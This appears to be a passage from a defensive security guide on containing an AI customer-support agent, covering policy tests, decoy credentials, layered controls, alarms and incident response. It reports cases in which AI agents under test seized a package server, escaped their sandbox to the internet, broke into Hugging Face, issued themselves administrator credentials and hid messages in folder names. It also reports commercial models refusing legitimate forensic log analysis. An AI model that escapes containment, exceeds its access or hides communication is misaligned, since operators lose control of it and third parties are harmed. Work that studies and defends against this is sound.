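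Larkfield then compares the requests that succeeded with a list of those that should succeed. An unexpected success is a policy bug, and an unexpected failure means the limits will stop the agent from doing part of its job.

The script finds what the rules allow, but it can't find a software flaw that lets an attacker get around them. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident shows how much this can matter. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could get software packages from an internal server. In late June, agents took over that server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable and resumed the tests on 7 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July, but early on 8 July agents reached the internet and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company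 that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and no outsider had injected a prompt to start the attack. A script run on 6 July that repeated only the known attacks could easily have reported the server as safe.

OpenAI now plans to use its own models to search for such flaws continuously. Larkfield could hire testers or run an attacking agent for the same purpose, starting with the broker because the support agent can always connect to it. An attacking agent needs much stricter isolation than a script because it may try to leave the copy.

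### Checks on the live network

The copy may differ from the real network, so Larkfield should also test the real one. A small program on the agent's machine can try a few forbidden connections every hour and raise an alarm if any succeeds. A connection can also fail because the target is switched off, so a second machine that has permission to connect should try the same target at the same time. If both attempts fail, the test doesn't show whether the firewall is working.

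Larkfield should run the script in the copy before any change to the firewall's or broker's rules takes effect. If the change lets through a request that used to fail, the system can hold the change until a second person approves the new access. The script and the blast-radius calculation also have to run on a schedule, because access can widen without a rule change, such as when someone sets up a service that needs no login or pastes another password into the wiki. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap.

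Decoy credentials can catch some attacks that get past these checks, and OpenAI has added "deception-based tripwires" to its monitoring plans. Larkfield could put a password for an invented server in an old ticket and a different one in the wiki. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so any attempt should be investigated. The support agent can't connect to the invented server, so the firewall has to raise the alarm when it blocks the attempt. The broker can also search outgoing replies for the decoy passwords. If the one from the old ticket appeared in a reply to somebody else, the control that restricts the agent to the current ticket would also have failed. Decoys won't catch an attacker who uses only the agent's permitted operations.

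### Pass criteria

A reviewer who didn't build the system should be able to decide from the results whether it passed.

| Test | Larkfield passes if |
|---|---|
| Script, through the broker | The five operations succeed on the ticket author's records and published articles, and every other request fails |
| Script, wording of refusals | The broker's answer is the same for another customer's order as for one that doesn't exist |
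| Script, direct connections | Only the connection to the broker succeeds |
| Live forbidden connections | The agent's machine fails to connect and the second machine succeeds |
| Rule change | The automatic check stops a deliberately faulty rule before it takes effect |
| Decoy | Using a decoy password alerts a named person within 30 minutes, even at a weekend |
| Revocation | A copy of the agent's token stops working once Larkfield revokes the original |
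| Single failure | With one rule deliberately broken, the agent can use no more services than the recorded figure |

A single unexpected success means the test has failed. Blocking 99.9 per cent of attacks would be an excellent result for a model, but a broker that refused 999 of 1,000 forbidden requests would still leave one that an attacker could use every time. The 30 minutes for the decoy is OpenAI's current target for notifying staff of worrying activity.

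### One faulty rule at a time

For the last test in the table, Larkfield breaks its own rules in the copy and counts what the agent can then use.

The test first changes the agent's firewall rule to permit every destination. The agent can then connect to all 200 services again and use 36 of them, the same number as before segmentation. It can use 32 of those 36 without the broker.

Larkfield then repairs the firewall and changes a broker rule to a wildcard, which permits any operation on any service for which the broker has a credential. If Larkfield took the quick route and gave the broker the old shared account, the support agent can use 60 services. If the broker holds separate credentials for each agent, the support agent can still use only the four services its credentials cover.

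That four leaves out a serious loss. The wildcard also removes the limit to one customer, so the agent can now read the orders and deliveries of all 50,000 customers. Only the broker's read-only credentials prevent it from deleting those records.

| What fails | Broker with separate credentials for each agent | Broker with the old shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 services | 4 services |
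| Firewall rule | 36 | 36 |
| Broker rule | 4 | 60 |
| Both rules | 36 | 122 |

If both rules fail and the broker uses the shared account, the total returns to 122, as if Larkfield had never restricted the agent. The firewall fault alone adds 32 services and the broker fault alone adds 56, which makes 88, but together they add 118. The other 30 are the services whose credentials are in the build server and the deployment store. The agent needs both faults to reach them, because it has to read the credentials through the broker and then connect directly. Larkfield would miss these 30 if its tests broke only one rule at a time.

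The figure of 60 also depends on the broker's machine being able to connect to all of those services. A separate list of four permitted destinations for the broker would keep the total at four even with the shared account, unless the same mistake also removed that list.

### Why layers fail together

A second layer adds much less protection when one mistake can disable both layers. Suppose each of the two rules is faulty on one day in 100. If the faults are independent, both rules are faulty on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each rule's faults instead come from mistakes that break both at once, both are faulty on about one day in 925, or once every two and a half years.

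A single administration account is one such common cause. If the same login controls the firewall and the broker, anyone who steals it can open both. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the agents inside Hugging Face used an internal connector with one shared credential, which had full administrator rights.

A mistake in a single source of policy can cause the same damage without an attacker. If Larkfield generates its firewall and broker rules from one file, a wildcard in that file ends up in both sets of rules. ASD's ACSC recommends a central service that decides on every request, which makes rules more consistent but spreads each mistake more widely. In the same guidance, it advises against relying on any single mechanism. Larkfield could follow both recommendations by using a central service for the broker's decisions and having a different administrator maintain the firewall's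 list by hand.

Layers can also depend on the same component. OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on the package server, and many shared one credential for it. Agents used the server to exchange messages and to reach the internet. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a less obvious connection at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used a model to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The sorting job could read the source code but not change it. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published new releases. An injection in a bug report could therefore affect the publishing job, which held Cline's release credentials.

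Monitoring should be just as independent, so Larkfield should keep its monitoring credentials where neither the agent nor the broker can reach them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

### Signals of an attack

Tight limits make an attack easier to notice. When Larkfield's agent used the shared account, an attempt to read a competitor's orders would have succeeded and looked like any other lookup. The broker now refuses such an attempt and logs the refusal. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls may appear before a successful one. Most of the 17,600 actions recorded at Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune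 (2026).

Ordinary mistakes cause failures too. If the model gets the order number wrong on 2 per cent of 1,000 tickets a day, sending an alert for each failure would produce 20 false alarms daily, and employees would soon stop reading them. Larkfield could send an alert only after several such failures on one ticket, or on several tickets from one customer. It should raise an alarm immediately if the agent requests anything outside the five operations, connects to anything except the broker, or uses a decoy, because its normal work involves none of these.

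An attack that stays within the agent's permissions produces no failures. If the agent reads an order and an injection makes it tell the customer that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, the broker records the same account, permitted operation and customer as it would for a legitimate reply. Only the text differs, which is one reason to keep the model's full input and output, as David C suggests. ASD's ACSC also recommends flagging differences between what an agent says it is doing and what it does. An employee could also read a random sample of replies, but Larkfield may still first hear of such an attack from the customer.

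The agent must not be able to change its own logs. ASD's ACSC also advises comparing several independent records. At Larkfield, the broker's log should match the logs of the four services. If the orders service records a lookup that the broker doesn't, someone has bypassed the broker.

### Detection and containment times in 2026

Two companies published enough dates to show how long each stage took.

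| Case | Start | First warning | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Agents gained administrator access on 26 June | Alert on 27 June | Server offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI after the rebuild | Agents reached the internet on 8 July | Alert on 19 July | First measures on 20 July |
| Cline's bug-report agent | Vulnerable from 21 December 2025 | Researcher's report on 1 January | Agent removed on 9 February |
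| Cline's release token | Misuse at 3.26 am on 17 February | Same morning | Token revoked by 11.23 am |

In the first and third cases, the company received an early warning and didn't act on it, so better sensors would not have helped much at that stage. OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Cline left the researcher's report unanswered for 39 days, then removed the agent within half an hour after he made the flaw public.

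OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is a judgement in hindsight about a system tuned after the event. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this change may matter more than the monitoring.

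An attacker can do a lot before anyone switches the agent off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face became administrators of several of its clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours, tl;dr sec reports. They spent about two and a half days inside, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, and part of the attack fell on a weekend. Larkfield should let whoever is on duty switch the agent off without asking a manager, since a false alarm would only mean answering tickets by hand for a few hours.

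### The response in order

Larkfield first revokes the agent's identity by disabling its account and cancelling the task tokens already issued. It also has to look for accounts the agent created. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had set up.

Next, Larkfield closes the agent's routes, including connections that are already open. This protects services that don't authenticate callers, and it cuts off any program the attacker has left running. Larkfield should isolate the machine but leave it on, because switching it off would erase evidence in its memory. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations have a way to interrupt or halt their agents. Larkfield should rehearse interrupting or halting its own agent.

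The third step is to preserve the logs before anyone starts cleaning up. Larkfield copies the records of the broker, firewall and ticket system, the model's inputs and outputs, and the agent's files to storage that none of those systems can change. A large attack may leave more evidence than people can read quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language models to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises choosing such a model before an incident.

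Larkfield then uses the blast-radius calculation to list every credential the agent could have read, and replaces them all, whether or not the logs show that the agent read them. Before Larkfield restricted the agent, the list would have included the shared account and the credentials for 50 more services. With all the limits working, it includes only passwords that people wrote in the tickets the agent handled. If the attacker may have taken over the broker, Larkfield has to replace the broker's credentials too.

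Replacing credentials gradually can let the attacker steal the new ones. After attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, in early 2026, its maintainers took a few days to replace its credentials. An advisory in GCVE's database says the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises revoking all the old credentials at once before issuing any new ones, although programs that depend on them will stop working for a while.

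Larkfield also has to try the old credentials to make sure they no longer work. In February, Cline's staff deleted the wrong release token and then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw. This did no harm, but the instruction could have installed malware instead. Rizwan writes that Cline now tests the credential itself.

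Keys that can create credentials also belong on the list. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier activity had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Changing passwords would not have stopped them while the server still accepted that key.

In the fifth step, Larkfield finds everything written from the agent's account since the attack began and moves it, along with the ticket that carried the injection, to a place other agents can't read. The search should include file and folder names, because OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names after the company rebuilt the server. If another agent has already read any of this text, Larkfield has to investigate that agent in the same way. The search should be short because the broker lets the support agent write only replies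 to tickets.

Finally, Larkfield restores the service with narrower rights. It fixes the fault that let the attack succeed, rebuilds the agent's machine from a clean copy and runs the scripted test again. The agent can return with access only to help articles while employees answer questions about orders. Larkfield adds order lookups once it knows how the attacker got in and has checked for other routes. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after shutting down the compromised server, and agents were on the internet within about a day. It later removed the package server from that environment.
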